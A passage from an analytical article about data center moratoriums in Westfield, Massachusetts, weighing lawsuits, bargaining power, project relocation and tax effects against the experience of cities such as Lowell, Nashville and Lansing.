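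The five cities suggest that the first deadline is often too early and that a pause can lead to a ban, but they are not a random sample and are far too few to predict what Westfield will do. Supporters of data centers have reason to worry about a ban, although one that followed a serious study would be better founded than one adopted in a single summer.

Charlotte's experience should concern Westfield most. Mello's committee started with more than twice as much time as Charlotte had, but it is still looking for outside expertise and wants to answer harder questions about the local aquifer and air. It could save months by adapting another city's rules on noise, setbacks and generators and researching only the questions specific to Westfield.

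### Bargaining power and lawsuits

A pause can also give a developer a reason to negotiate. In Lowell, Councilor Robinson said Markley could get the moratorium lifted by working out a real agreement with the neighborhood. Markley instead went to court and got permission for its earlier plans within about four months.

The city's position was weak because Markley already had permits for much of what it wanted. A city has more power over a company that still needs an approval, as Servistar would if it lost its appeal. However, a Massachusetts city can't end a moratorium early through a private negotiation alone. It has to pass another zoning amendment, so a developer can't be sure that the council will approve what the mayor promises.

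One reader of InsideLowell argued that the pause was unnecessary because the city could refuse Markley's expansions while it negotiated. A city can do that when a project needs a discretionary permit, but not when the zoning allows the project by right. Even when the permit is discretionary, a board that refused an application only to gain leverage would invite an appeal.

Moratoriums attract lawsuits mainly when they stop a company that has already chosen a site. DCB Nashville, a data center developer, sued in federal court after Nashville paused the company's project near the city's zoo and agreed to take the land by eminent domain, the power to buy property without the owner's consent. Judge Eli Richardson dismissed the suit, but the company plans to file an amended complaint, West Kentucky Star reported. The pause was due to run through December 1, 2026.

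So far, the threat of litigation has affected local governments more than actual judgments have. Lowell settled, and Hood County gave up on a moratorium before anyone sued. Westfield's moratorium carries less legal risk because Servistar's lawsuit is about the Planning Board's refusal to extend the company's permit, not the moratorium, and no other developer has a known project in the city.

### Projects that go elsewhere

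Broad moratoriums create uncertainty and can push developers toward places with more predictable rules, according to a comment reported by S&P Global. The AI Now Institute, which favors pauses, also says in *Bans and Moratoriums* that developers may respond to local restrictions by choosing states with weaker protections, and it therefore argues for a federal moratorium.

It is reasonable to predict that moratoriums will drive developers away, but the pauses that have ended provide little evidence of how often this happens. Lansing, Michigan, shows how hard the effect is to measure. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reports that some residents warned the 182-day moratorium would drive developers to other cities. But Deep Green, the company that had wanted to build downtown, withdrew in April, about three months before the council voted. The moratorium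 therefore did not cause the withdrawal, though the months of argument beforehand may have contributed.

The effect on Westfield would depend on where the project went. If it moved to another New England city, Westfield would avoid the diesel exhaust and the risk to its aquifer, but the data center would still use the same regional power market and could still raise Westfield's electricity bills. Only a move outside New England would avoid the effect on bills, and the people living near the new site would then bear the harms.

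### Jobs and taxes

A one-year delay costs much less than losing a project for good. Representative Michael Finn, who led the push for the state's sales tax exemption, told CommonWealth Beacon that the Servistar campus would become Westfield's largest taxpayer on the day it opened. But under Servistar's own schedule, the first year's payment would be about $0.5 million, less than half what the city expected from the planned Turnpike Industrial Park.

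Finn's better argument is Virginia, where data center growth allowed cuts in residential property taxes. A permanent ban might cost a city revenue on that scale, if developers wanted to build there. A one-year pause mostly hurts construction workers, who can't easily wait for the next project. Their unions have opposed pauses in Lowell and Lansing, and their case is stronger where a developer has financing and is ready to hire.

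### Pauses with no project to stop

A moratorium has little immediate effect where nobody is ready to build. CommonWealth Beacon reported in March that Massachusetts had 55 data centers, none of them hyperscale. Mayor Michael McCabe said then that Westfield's campus was still "in a holding pattern". Because the site was unlikely to have electricity before about 2031, a pause ending in 2027 would not by itself have delayed the campus's opening.

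But the same facts mean the pause has few drawbacks. Matt Kakley, a spokesperson for the regional grid operator, said New England benefits from watching how other regions handle data centers before many arrive. City councils can benefit in the same way. Northampton can write its rules before anyone has applied, while Lowell is writing its rules around a working data center, with lawsuits under way and a company that already has permits.
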